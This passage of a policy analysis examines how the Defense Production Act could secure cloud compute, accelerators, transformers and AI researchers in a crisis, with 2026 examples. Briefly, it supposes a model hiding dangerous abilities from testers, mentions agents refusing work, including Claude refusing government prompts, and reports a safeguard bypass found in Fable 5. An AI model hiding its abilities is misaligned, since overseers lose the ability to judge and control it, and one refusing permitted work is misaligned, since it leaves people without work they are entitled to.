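The effect on other buyers would depend on the size of the order and how Nvidia distributed the delay. At an assumed $50,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server, 20,000 accelerators would cost $1 billion. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter it reported in August 2026 was $96.2 billion, or about $1.06 billion a day. If Nvidia spread the delay across all its customers, each would wait about one more day, but if it took all 20,000 accelerators from one startup, that startup could lose its whole order.

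Diverting finished servers resembles the 3M case, in which the first respirators reached FEMA ten days after the president's memorandum. Delivery could be even faster, because servers in an American warehouse do not need a foreign government's permission to leave. But warehouse stock is limited, so after the first deliveries the agency would depend on new production and shipments from abroad.

### Why raising output takes longer

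General Motors finished its ventilators 145 days after it got the contract, in a plant that had been idle. Chip suppliers have no such spare capacity. "Everybody is really running flat out," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in August. The company expected its revenue to grow about 70% in the following year, but said revenue could have doubled with enough supply. By those figures, about 15% of demand would go unmet.

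Nvidia named memory as its biggest constraint. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's capacity for advanced chips and packaging was also tight in July. Adding packaging lines would require more equipment, and the wait for it is up to eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

Substrate capacity takes even longer to expand. In November 2026, Kinsus agreed to expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level. Nvidia expects production to begin in the second half of 2027 and the additional capacity to be ready in the third quarter of 2028, about 20 to 22 months after the announcement. Nvidia already has strong commercial reasons to hurry, so a government order alone seems unlikely to shorten that schedule much.

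Funding might help more than priority orders when a supplier cannot afford to expand. Shoquist said that makers of optical parts had the technology but lacked the capital to build enough factories, so Nvidia invested in them. The government could do something similar with Title III funding.

A rating could still raise accelerator output if one American-made input were holding up production. For example, an American toolmaker might have to deliver a packaging machine to a US accelerator plant before delivering one to a phone-chip plant. The country would get more accelerators but fewer phone chips. If every factory that needed the machine made accelerators, the rating would only change which one expanded first.

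### The 2021 shortage and first call for US buyers

The federal government responded to the 2021 chip shortage, in which carmakers had to stop production for lack of cheap but essential chips, mainly by gathering information and spending money. In September 2021, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers to voluntarily provide data on inventories and bottlenecks. The department reported in January 2022 that buyers' median stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. In August 2022, President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which included $39 billion in incentives for companies to build and expand chip factories in the United States.

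The data helped officials see where the shortages were, but could not produce more chips, and the factories would take years. In an AI emergency, officials would need to know within days who had accelerators in stock and who was waiting for them. They could use Title VII to compel companies to answer, but collecting the data regularly beforehand would save time.

Some members of Congress want American buyers to have priority even without an emergency. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 Senate proposal, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to US customers before exporting them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill, but Congress dropped it from the final law that December.

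The proposal would have redirected only chips that companies planned to sell to those countries. It would not have reserved any for the government, so most would probably have gone to the large cloud companies and AI developers that already buy the most chips.

Existing law might let a president go further. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* suggests that a president could use Title I to make manufacturers put domestic customers ahead of foreign ones. Such a general rule for accelerators would probably control their distribution in the civilian market, so the president would have to make the findings of scarcity and hardship in section 101(b). It would also invite the kind of retaliation that 3M warned about. South Korea and Taiwan buy accelerators too, and the United States cannot make enough of its own without their memory and wafers.

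### Who can issue orders for power equipment

New accelerators cannot run without electricity. The government already uses the Act for energy, and in 2026 President Trump authorized more departments to issue Title I orders.

The relevant power is section 101(c), which is separate from the national defense orders that agencies used during the pandemic. It lets the president allocate materials, equipment and services, or give priority to contracts for them, to "maximize domestic energy supplies". According to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), the department using this power must find that the items are scarce, critical and essential for purposes such as producing energy or building energy facilities, and that the work cannot reasonably go ahead without the order.

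The Commerce Department used to hold this power, although the Energy Department had a procedure for making some of the findings. On March 13, 2026, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* let the energy secretary use it independently. The order also clarified that an agency head who already has authority under the Act can take an action without first recommending it to the president. The law firm Covington expects that energy policy under the Act could gradually move from Commerce to Energy, which would affect data centers' power supplies.

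A second White House order titled *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), signed on September 8, added the interior secretary. It also split the ordinary Title I authority over energy, which had belonged to the energy secretary alone. Each secretary can now act independently on the forms of energy "under their purview", but the order does not define those forms. Disputes between secretaries over energy go first to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body. If they involve military operations or defense infrastructure, they also go to the National Security Council.

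Interior's rule on priority and allocation orders took effect on December 4, 2026, a week before Title I is due to expire. The department adopted the Energy Department's existing procedures with minor changes. According to Headwaters Wire, it skipped the usual public comment period before the rule took effect, citing the national energy emergency Trump declared in January 2025 and the public's earlier comments on the Energy Department's version.

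For an AI emergency, section 101(c) would best fit equipment for a new power plant. A transformer that only connects a data center to the grid is harder to justify, because it increases electricity use rather than supply. If the data center were needed for national defense, an agency could instead use an ordinary priority order. But two departments could give the same rating to orders at the same transformer factory. Neither order would then have priority over the other, and the dispute might go to the White House.

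### What priority does to the transformer queue

Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances or power a data center, are especially hard to get quickly. SAFE, a group that campaigns for energy security, says the largest ones take several years to arrive after they are ordered. This estimate is imprecise, and SAFE supports federal spending on the grid, but Trump's April determination on grid equipment also cites long production times and dependence on imports.

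Suppose an American factory makes ten large transformers a month and has orders for 240, so a new customer would normally wait two years. An agency places a DO order for five and gets half of next month's output. The other customers each wait about half a month longer, and the factory still makes 120 transformers a year. If the agency ordered 60, the other customers would wait six months longer.

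Transformers are also harder to divert than servers. Manufacturers usually build large ones to one customer's design, so a finished unit may not suit another site. The agency would probably get a place on the production line, then have to wait for design, materials, construction and testing. A manufacturer of large gas turbines with a full order book would also have to choose whose order to delay.

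Changing who gets equipment first can still be worthwhile, because it can increase the country's usable AI compute without adding any equipment. If a data center has 50,000 accelerators but cannot switch them on for lack of a transformer, giving it one that another company had ordered as a spare would let it use all of them. The other company would have less protection against a breakdown, which could be a serious loss if it ran part of the grid.

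### The money to make more

Increasing the supply of transformers falls under Title III. On April 20, 2026, Trump signed five determinations that allow the Energy Department to use it. Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* lists their subjects as coal and power plants, large energy projects, grid equipment, petroleum, and natural gas. The grid determination, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), includes transformers, circuit breakers, and the special steel used in electrical equipment. It waives several of Title III's usual requirements, citing the energy emergency.

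These determinations do not give any customer's order priority. Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* notes that they do not require companies to do anything, and that their importance depends on the funding behind them. There was little sign of funding at first. ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks* reported that the determinations came without named projects, budgets or deadlines.

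Congress had appropriated $1 billion for work under the Act, but the Federation of American Scientists noted that some of it might already be committed to a Pentagon deal with the mining company MP Materials. The Defense Department requested another $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, nearly 100 times what Congress had provided for 2026. If Congress approved the request, some of the new money could go to energy projects.

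In mid-October, almost six months after the determinations, the Department of Energy promised up to $50 million under the Act to upgrade existing power lines (*Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project*, 2026). The department expects the project to add 290 megawatts of transmission capacity. That would be enough for 145,000 accelerators if each needed two kilowatts, including cooling, and if power plants could supply the electricity. The project will take 48 months, but the department says the upgrades will come one to four years sooner than conventional ones would.

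Boudreau (2026), in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*, reports that the Department of Energy turned to the Act as an older infrastructure grant was running out, so some of the Act's funding may replace earlier support instead of adding to it. At the end of October, the department separately offered $237 million for grid components, including up to $50 million to refurbish and reuse existing equipment (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity to Strengthen America's Grid*, 2026). Refurbishment could be especially useful in an emergency because repairing an old transformer may be quicker than waiting for a new one.

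President Biden had made a similar determination on transformers in June 2022 (White House, *Memorandum on Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303*, 2022). Almost four years later, Trump still found the country's capacity to produce grid equipment "dangerously limited". Growing demand from data centers and other users partly explains this, but the experience also suggests that a determination achieves little until someone pays for new capacity.

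Another policy may make power equipment harder to get in the short term. In August 2026, Trump authorized the energy secretary to block transactions with foreign entities that pose a national security risk to the power grid, according to Willrich's *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* (2026). Attorneys quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* expect the limits on imported equipment to make some projects slower and more expensive. The restrictions might protect the grid from sabotage, but they could also lengthen waits for American-made equipment.

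An agency that needed new accelerators within weeks should therefore send them to a data center with spare power. If no data center had any, the agency could replace older accelerators with newer ones that do more work for the same electricity. The new servers would have to fit the building's cooling and power systems, but the agency would not have to wait years for a transformer.

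## Redirecting developer staff

A government that had secured accelerators and electricity would still need people who understood the models. Title I gives it little control over those people, because the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* excludes "contracts of employment" from the priority power. The government can order an AI company to supply a service that its engineers perform, but it cannot order an engineer to stay at the company or to work for the government.

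### What the exclusion leaves open

An agency can put a priority rating on a company's agreement to test a model because it is a contract for services, rather than a contract of employment like the one between the company and an engineer. The company then assigns staff to the work as it would for any other customer.

The exclusion for employment contracts appears only in the priority half of section 101(a). The allocation half covers "services" without mentioning employment, so a president might argue that he can allocate engineers' labor. That argument looks weak because Congress is unlikely to have protected workers from priority orders while letting the president assign them to jobs through a broader power. The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude, would give a court another reason to reject it. Executive Order 13603, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Civilian personnel*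 section, directs the labor secretary to collect workforce data, make plans and promote training, and it doesn't treat labor as something to allocate either.

Self-employed consultants are a harder case because they have no contract of employment with their clients, so a literal reading of the Act would allow a rated order for their services. But the constitutional objection to forcing a consultant to work would be about as strong as for an employee, and officials would do better to offer a good fee.

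The government also cannot keep staff in place by limiting pay, because the Act's wage controls lapsed in 1953. A competitor could hire away half a team during a rated contract.

### Ordering an evaluation

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a developer's new model can break into the control systems of power companies. It could place a rated contract that specifies the model, the tests and the delivery date. A firm that sells evaluations would have few grounds to refuse. A developer that tests only its own models could say it does not offer the service. The Commerce Department would then have to direct it to accept the contract.

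The contract could name the lead researchers and require the agency's approval to replace them. That clause would bind the company, which could assign those researchers to the work, but it would not stop them from quitting.

If the job needed 30 evaluators for four weeks, it would take 120 evaluator-weeks. If 10 people quit on the first day, the other 20 would need six weeks, assuming everyone was equally productive. The delay would be longer if the people who left had designed the tests.

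### Moving named researchers to a federal team

Officials might instead demand that five named researchers join a government laboratory. The agency would need an employment contract with each researcher to make them federal employees, and it cannot compel them to sign.

The government could try to leave the researchers on the company's payroll and order their work as a service. This would be easier to defend if the company still supervised them and had to deliver a defined result, such as a report on the model's weaknesses. If federal officials set the researchers' tasks every day, the arrangement would look like federal employment. Either way, a researcher could refuse the assignment but might be fired for it.

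Researchers who volunteered to work for an agency might still need their employer's help. Most have probably signed confidentiality agreements, and much of what they know is useful only with access to the company's code and records. The agency could hire them and also place a rated contract with the company for documents and technical support.

### A mass resignation

An order could itself cause staff to quit. If the Pentagon had ordered Anthropic in February 2026 to retrain Claude, the company would have had to ask its researchers to remove safeguards that some of them had built.

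If half of those employees had resigned, Anthropic would have had to report the delay and propose a new delivery date. Its executives would probably not have committed a crime, since only willful violations of Title I are crimes, though prosecutors might have looked for signs that they encouraged the resignations. A court could have told the company to keep trying, but it would almost certainly not have ordered former employees back to work.

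A company in this position could use its rating to buy help from an outside engineering firm, because that is a contract for services. It could not use the rating to hire employees, because the exclusion also covers new employment contracts. General Motors filled its ventilator jobs with volunteers and temporary workers, and Ventec's staff were there to explain the machine to them, but replacement AI researchers would have to learn a system just after its designers had left.

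Resignations would do less harm to an order for computing time, because the agency can bring its own software and the staff to run it. The cloud company would still need some technicians to prepare the accelerators.

### The meat-plant order

In April 2020 the government tried to keep meat and poultry plants running while their workers were falling ill. COVID-19 outbreaks had cut output at some plants, and actions by some states had closed large ones. On April 28 President Trump signed *Executive Order 13917* (Federal Register, 2020). According to the order, closing one large beef plant could mean the loss of more than 10 million servings a day. In it, Trump made the section 101(b) findings for meat and poultry, gave the agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue, Title I authority over the food supply chain, and told him to ensure that plants kept operating in line with federal health guidance.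 The order repeated the exclusion of employment contracts.

Many people took this as a command to stay open. But in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods*, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit found that the order "had no immediate legal effect" because it only delegated power to Perdue (Willett, 2022). On May 5, Perdue's department wrote to companies, saying that their closed plants "should" reopen as soon as they had implemented the health guidance and that it would take action under the Act if necessary. The department never issued a Title I order to any meatpacker.

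The plants reopened anyway. *Lest We Forget* (Enger, 2025), a law review article highly critical of the policy, reports that on May 8 Perdue announced the reopening of 14 major plants, seven of them owned by Tyson Foods. On June 9, six weeks after the executive order, he said plants were operating at more than 95% of their 2019 level.

| Date in 2020 | Reported COVID-19 cases among meat-plant workers | Reported deaths |
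|---|---|---|
| April 27 | 3,963 | 27 |
| June 9 | 26,151 | 90 |
| December 11 | 50,123 | 255 |

Enger argues that Perdue's letters worked as intended and that workers suffered as a result. The case counts cannot show how many infections the reopenings caused, since testing was expanding and the virus was also spreading outside the plants. But the government did little to make reopening safe. The health guidance was not binding, and after the reopenings Agriculture Department officials could not confirm to a Senate committee that plants were following it.

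It is also unclear how much the order achieved. The companies wanted to open, and according to Enger the final text closely followed a draft the industry had sent to the administration. The order may have influenced the companies less than it influenced state and local officials, who could close plants and also received a letter from Perdue.

Neither the order nor the letters could make workers come in. Attendance depended on what the companies offered and on how badly workers needed the money. In the Texas lawsuits that led to the *Glenn* ruling, workers and their families alleged that Tyson offered a substantial cash bonus for three months of perfect attendance and knew that some employees were working while sick. Perdue's 95% figure measured plant operations, so it does not show how many people stayed home or how many had been replaced.

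AI researchers would probably be harder to bring back to work than meat workers. Meatpacking pays poorly for its risks, and many meat workers could not afford to lose their jobs, whereas a senior researcher usually has savings and other job offers. Researchers can do much of their work from home, so an epidemic would disrupt it less, but their objections to an order might be a bigger obstacle.

### Tyson's defense in court

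The companies had hoped the executive order would protect them from lawsuits. On the day he signed it, Trump said it would "solve any liability problems". When workers' families sued in state courts, Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court, citing a law that covers anyone "acting under" a federal officer.

The Fifth Circuit ruled against Tyson in July 2022. "Tyson was exhorted, but it was not directed," Judge Willett wrote. The Eighth Circuit had reached the same result in December 2021, in a case about deaths among workers at a plant in Waterloo, Iowa. Judge Kelly wrote that opinion. The decision was unanimous, according to Public Citizen, which represented one of the families.

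Some trial judges had accepted Tyson's argument. In *Johnson v. Tyson Foods*, a judge on the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee kept a similar case in federal court. A Texas judge did the same, but the Fifth Circuit later found in *Fields v. Brown* that this conflicted with *Glenn*. On February 21, 2023, the Supreme Court declined to hear Tyson's appeal in *Glenn*, according to SCOTUSblog's *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Glenn*.

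These appeals settled only which courts would hear the cases, not whether Tyson was liable or how far section 707 protects a company that obeys an order. But Tyson would have trouble using that protection if nobody had ordered it to do anything. An AI company would face the same problem if it kept engineers on exhausting shifts because officials had urged it to, and one of the engineers sued.

A rated contract would put the company in a stronger position than Tyson's. Willett distinguished Tyson from companies such as Boeing that had successfully claimed to act for the government, because those companies were filling government contracts.

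### Temporary hiring and the executive reserve

The government cannot compel AI researchers to work for it, so it has to recruit them. Section 703 of the Act lets agency heads hire people to carry out the Act without the usual competitive process. They can also offer pay outside the normal civil-service scale, up to the rate for the scale's former top grade, but this is still far less than leading AI companies pay. Executive Order 13603 excludes the power to set this special pay from its general delegation to agencies, so an agency might need White House approval before offering it.

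Researchers could also work for the government while their companies kept paying them. Under section 710, the president may appoint unpaid people of "outstanding experience and ability", normally as advisers. The agency head must certify that nobody suitable was available for a full-time salaried job, and the agency must publish the appointee's name and private employer. Unpaid appointees may advise on policy but not make it. This limit is important because an AI company's employee might be advising on an order against that company or a competitor.

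The same section allows paid consultants but caps their pay at $50 a day, so section 703 would be more useful for hiring anyone who needed a salary.

Section 710 also authorizes an executive reserve, which Levin describes as a volunteer body of industry executives whom the government could train in advance. Agencies may set up their own units, with members from companies or from outside full-time federal service. To activate a unit, the homeland security secretary must determine in writing that an emergency affects national defense and that the agency needs the unit. The agency head must also notify the president's homeland security adviser. The agency can then hire the members under section 703.

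None of these steps has a waiting period, so an agency could activate a unit within days once it had recruited and trained the members. The reserve is meant for executive positions, so it would suit someone who had managed a large computing cluster better than a researcher needed for hands-on testing. An agency could hire that researcher directly.

These hiring powers lapse whenever Title I does, so an agency planning to rely on them would need a backup under ordinary hiring law.

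### Voluntary agreements between competitors

Companies could also lend experts to a joint team while continuing to employ them. Competing developers might share test results, divide the search for software flaws, or send staff to examine one another's models. Some of this could expose them to antitrust claims. A voluntary agreement under section 708 would protect them, even if Title I had lapsed.

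The steps come after the liability shield in § 4557 of the U.S. Code. The president, or an official with delegated power, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs.

| Step | Minimum wait |
|---|---|
| The sponsoring official consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission | 10 days before talking to companies |
| The attorney general approves the talks | None |
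| The sponsor announces a meeting to draft the agreement | 7 days before the meeting |
| The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress | None |
| The attorney general finds that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably do | None |

If the two waiting periods run consecutively, they total 17 days, plus time for drafting and legal review. An agency must also have procedural rules in place, and it must publish new ones at least 30 days before they take effect. Executive Order 13603 lets agencies adopt Homeland Security's rules instead of writing their own.

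If an event "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure", the president can skip the 10-day consultation by personally determining that a specific agreement is necessary. An AI-driven attack that disabled part of the power grid would qualify, but a model's dangerous behavior in testing would not qualify if it caused no damage.

During COVID-19, the process took much longer than the legal minimum. FEMA completed its agreement with medical suppliers 143 days after Trump delegated the power to make one. GAO counts it as the only overarching agreement of the pandemic. The agreement shows that competitors can coordinate supplies under federal supervision, but it is weak evidence that they would lend one another their best people.

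The Pentagon's munitions effort also started slowly. In his June 2026 memorandum, Trump made the required finding about a threat to national defense and let the defense secretary pursue voluntary agreements (Reuters, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains*, 2026). Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for the industrial base, said the aim was to let suppliers discuss shared problems and "essentially collude". *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reported that he had been pushing for this for nine months. The memorandum only allowed talks to begin, so the Pentagon still had to complete the later steps.

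Once an agreement is in force, companies must keep records and a federal employee must attend their meetings. The antitrust defense covers only actions within the agreement's scope, and a company that invokes it must prove that it qualifies. Participants must be reasonably representative of the industry, so an agreement between only the two largest AI developers might not qualify.

Companies also get some protection against customers' claims for breach of contract. A developer could argue in its defense that it broke a contract mainly because it had sent engineers to the joint team in an emergency, but it would still have to limit the customer's losses. An agreement can last five years and be renewed, so AI companies could settle one well before an emergency. It could include which experts each company would send and who would pay them, though the companies could not promise that those experts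 would agree to go.

### How much AI agents reduce the need for staff

AI agents now write most of the code at leading labs, which makes some of this work easier to obtain. Agents have no employment contracts, so an agency can order their work like any other service. With priority access to a developer's best model, an agency could have thousands of agents search for software flaws or write tests, even if many of the developer's engineers had quit.

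Agents could also help outsiders take over an unfamiliar system by reading its code, tracing its errors and writing the missing documentation. But agents can learn much less about decisions nobody wrote down. The people who trained a model may know why they dropped a dataset, which warnings were false alarms, and which safeguard fails under heavy use. Some staff also hold passwords or approval rights that a company should not give to an agent, and technicians still have to replace failed equipment in the data center.

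It is harder to leave judging the results to AI agents when the emergency concerns the model itself. If officials suspect that a model is hiding dangerous abilities, they should not rely on copies of that model to test for those abilities. They could use another developer's model, but they would still want people who know how the suspect model normally behaves. Agents can also refuse work, and fixing that may require the developer's staff, as it did when Claude refused some government prompts in 2025.

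As agents do more of the work, a lab may need fewer people but depend more on each of them. Suppose an evaluation that once needed 30 people now needs five, who direct agents. Losing three people would once have removed a tenth of the team, but now it would remove more than half. The government would find it easier to recruit five people than 30, but it would have fewer substitutes if they said no.

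An agency could find out how serious this problem is before an emergency by paying a developer to let an outside team, using AI agents, repeat an old evaluation without help from the original staff. The points where the team got stuck would show which knowledge the developer needed to write down and which people the government would most need to persuade.

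## How long an order would take in an AI crisis

A well-prepared agency could probably have extra cloud capacity about five days after an emergency became obvious. Without preparation, the same order would take about seven weeks from the time officials recognized the emergency. Servers already built would take 11 days to several months to arrive, and new accelerators would take at least four and a half months.

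These estimates are rough because no priority order is known to have redirected AI compute in an emergency. They combine legal deadlines, dates from the pandemic and assumptions.

### A range for each stage

| Stage | Cloud capacity (days) | Finished servers (days) | New chips (days) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the emergency | 0–57 | 0–57 | 0–57 | Low: an open attack. High: first reported US COVID-19 case to Trump's finding on medical supplies |
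| Deciding to act | 1–15 | 1–15 | 1–15 | Low: assumed. High: that finding to the 3M memorandum |
| Finding a supplier | 1–7 | 1–7 | 7–30 | GM's seven-day search for parts; the rest assumed |
| Writing and funding the order | 1–12 | 1–12 | 12–30 | GM's 12 days from memorandum to contract; the rest assumed |
| Acceptance | 1–21 | 1–21 | 1–21 | Six hours, rounded up, to 15 working days |
| Changeover or delivery | 1–21 | 7–112 | 120–670 | Explained below |
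| Suspension by a court | 0–27 | 0–27 | 0–27 | High: time to the first ruling in Anthropic's California case |
| Total | 5–160 | 11–251 | 141–850 | |

The low estimate for cloud capacity is one day, about the time needed to copy a petabyte of data over a fast connection. The high estimate of 21 days allows time for security checks and for engineers to adapt custom software.

The low estimate for finished servers is seven days, if a US warehouse has them in stock and a data center has room and power for them. The high estimate is the 16-week wait one dealer described in 2026. A priority rating should shorten that wait unless the server maker is short of parts or its other orders have the same rating.

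The 120-day estimate for new chips assumes three months to make the processors and one month to package them and build the servers. It also assumes that a factory has production slots to give up. The high estimate is roughly 22 months, the time Nvidia's substrate supplier needs to expand.

The high totals assume that every stage goes badly, which is unlikely. They are most useful for showing which stages take longest. Production takes up most of the time for new chips, so faster paperwork would barely help. Cloud capacity needs no production time, and officials control much of the delay.

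### Which delays add up

Some stages have to happen in order. Officials must notice an emergency before they can decide to act on it, and a company must receive an order before it can accept it. Other stages can overlap. Officials can look for a supplier while the White House is deciding, and a willing supplier can start work before the contract is ready, as GM and Ventec did.

Suppose an unprepared agency uses the 15 days of deciding to find a cloud company, then sets a six-hour deadline for acceptance. If no court intervenes, the remaining delay is:

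15 days to decide + 12 to write the order + 1 for acceptance + 21 for changeover = 49 days

An agency that already had a rated contract and had completed security checks could do several of the one-day steps on the same day. If its software was already on the provider's machines, the agency might have the first accelerators running within a day or two.

Recognition is the hardest stage to predict, because a company may have the first evidence. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. These private talks began in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and secure communications, issued a public warning in early December, at least ten weeks after the talks began. If the companies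 had kept quiet, officials might have learned of the problem much later.

Officials may also hesitate because a public order would reveal the emergency. Bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value after the news about encryption, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). A large cloud company that had to delay its customers' work might have to tell its investors why.

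### How much time a lawsuit could cost

A lawsuit delays an order only if a judge suspends the order. If the company complied under protest, the agency might already be using the accelerators by the time the judge ruled.

The Anthropic designations show how widely court delays can vary. Judge Lin blocked the government's actions 27 days after Hegseth announced the first designation and issued her final ruling 181 days after the announcement. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. If a judge suspended a Title I order on its first day and took 27 days to decide whether to keep it suspended, the agency would lose about four weeks. If the judge then kept it suspended until a final ruling, the order would be useless in most emergencies.

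Objections to an order may come from someone other than the company that receives it. In 2026 the Energy Department issued a Title I order involving the oil company Sable, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote an opinion relying on the same powers. Sable welcomed the order and asked a federal court to rule that it no longer had to comply with state law, according to the Roosevelt Institute (2026). A cloud company might likewise accept an order willingly while its displaced customers sued.

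### What officials once knew about AI compute

An agency can save days by knowing beforehand who has suitable accelerators. The government briefly had a reporting system that could have helped.

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers to report their training runs, their safety tests and how they protected model weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the administration was beginning to enforce the requirement to disclose safety tests at the end of January 2024, about 90 days after Biden signed the order. The companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard.

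President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*), so the reporting requirement had been in use for less than a year. It also took 90 days to start, which may be too long in a crisis. Officials could ask for the information much faster, but only if they already had a questionnaire, a list of companies and someone to check the answers.

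### What the government can see now

The government has since gained a different kind of access. Trump's June 2 executive order told national security agencies to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). It also called for a voluntary process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model was covered. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) points out that outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covered.

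VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff to help test them.

Officials can now test new models themselves, so they may know more about what the models can do than they did under Biden's order. But none of the published arrangements requires companies to report who owns or rents which accelerators, which clusters are free, or which hospitals depend on them.

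For a cloud order, officials could learn some of this by phone, since a few companies rent out most accelerators. Regular reports would be more reliable. The Commerce Department already surveys industries under Title VII and has studied or is studying microelectronics, according to GAO. In November 2026, Commerce and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 organizations involved in 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. A quarterly survey of the largest accelerator owners would involve far fewer companies.

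### Staff, money and draft orders

An order for computing power needs people who know the technology and people who know the Act, and at present they mostly work in different agencies. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. FEMA coordinates use of the Act across the government, a role that Schadlow, in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, describes as "increasingly misplaced". The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which can already rate orders, so NSA staff could help write one for a military program. A civilian program would need a similar arrangement with Homeland Security.

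The agency also needs money it can legally spend on computing, such as the $57.6 million for the 30-day order in the earlier example. Congress provided emergency money early in the pandemic, but an agency cannot count on Congress to act that quickly again.

Officials could write most of an order before knowing what the emergency would be. They could settle the price, security rules and technical contacts, and leave blanks for the number of accelerators, the delivery date and the date by which they must review the rating. They would also need an approved program that clearly covered the work, and the Act would have to be in force.

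Officials could test the plan with an unannounced exercise. Renting 100 accelerators for two days at $4 an hour each would cost $19,200. Officials could time each step and might find, for example, that nobody on duty at the cloud company could accept a rated order on a Sunday.

Some of the capacity might not require an order. Anthropic promised "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but did not say how large it would be or whether the government could use it to defend against an attack. If officials settled both points in advance, they could start some urgent work while they prepared a priority order for more capacity.

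### The export order on Anthropic's models

The government acted on AI companies three times in 2026 without using Title I. The fastest action began on June 12, three days after Anthropic released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. that required it to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it began removing access for everyone that day. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic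 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that both models were off by the next day and that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

The episode is good evidence that an AI company will obey a legal order within hours, even if it thinks the order is mistaken. It also shows the risk of acting on thin evidence. Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all of them could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. If officials had seized a data center on the same evidence, they would have displaced its customers for little benefit.

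### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the directive, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI agreed and began with a small group of partners on June 26, as it explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. The administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. It cleared a broad launch 12 days after the preview began, on July 8.

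This was formally a request, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls became an implicit threat to every developer. That threat may also make companies agree faster to an informal request for computing power. A cloud company would still want a rated order for legal protection, so officials in a hurry could call first and send the order the same day.

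### The cryptography pause

The NSA's request that companies pause research on breaking encryption took much longer to have an effect. Wheatley, relaying a Reuters report, writes that Anthropic paused in October and Google and OpenAI in November, but VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause in their joint statement of December 5. They said they had restricted access to their findings and added safeguards to stop their models from being used to find such flaws. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no pause took place, because the statement had another purpose. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the companies and the administration were trying to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings.

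| Action in 2026 | Time before the company complied | How long the restriction lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Anthropic's two models | Less than a day | 18 days |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | In place at launch | 12 days |
| Request to pause cryptography research | Probably weeks or months after talks began | Reportedly still in place in early December |

All three actions limited what companies did, and none gave the government any computing power. A company can switch off a model in minutes, whereas handing over a cluster means moving other customers' jobs and checking security. Withdrawing a popular model frees the accelerators that were running it, but the company decides what to do with them. These actions therefore show how quickly companies can agree, but provide little evidence of how long handing over computing power would take.

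### How far AI could advance during the delay

Some experts put the best Chinese models about 90 days behind the leading US systems, according to Wheatley. By this rough estimate, officials might have about that long before a dangerous ability spreads. A prepared agency that needed five days for a cloud order would use about 6% of that time, while an unprepared one that needed 49 days would use more than half. New chips would take 141 days or more, so they would arrive after the rival models had caught up.

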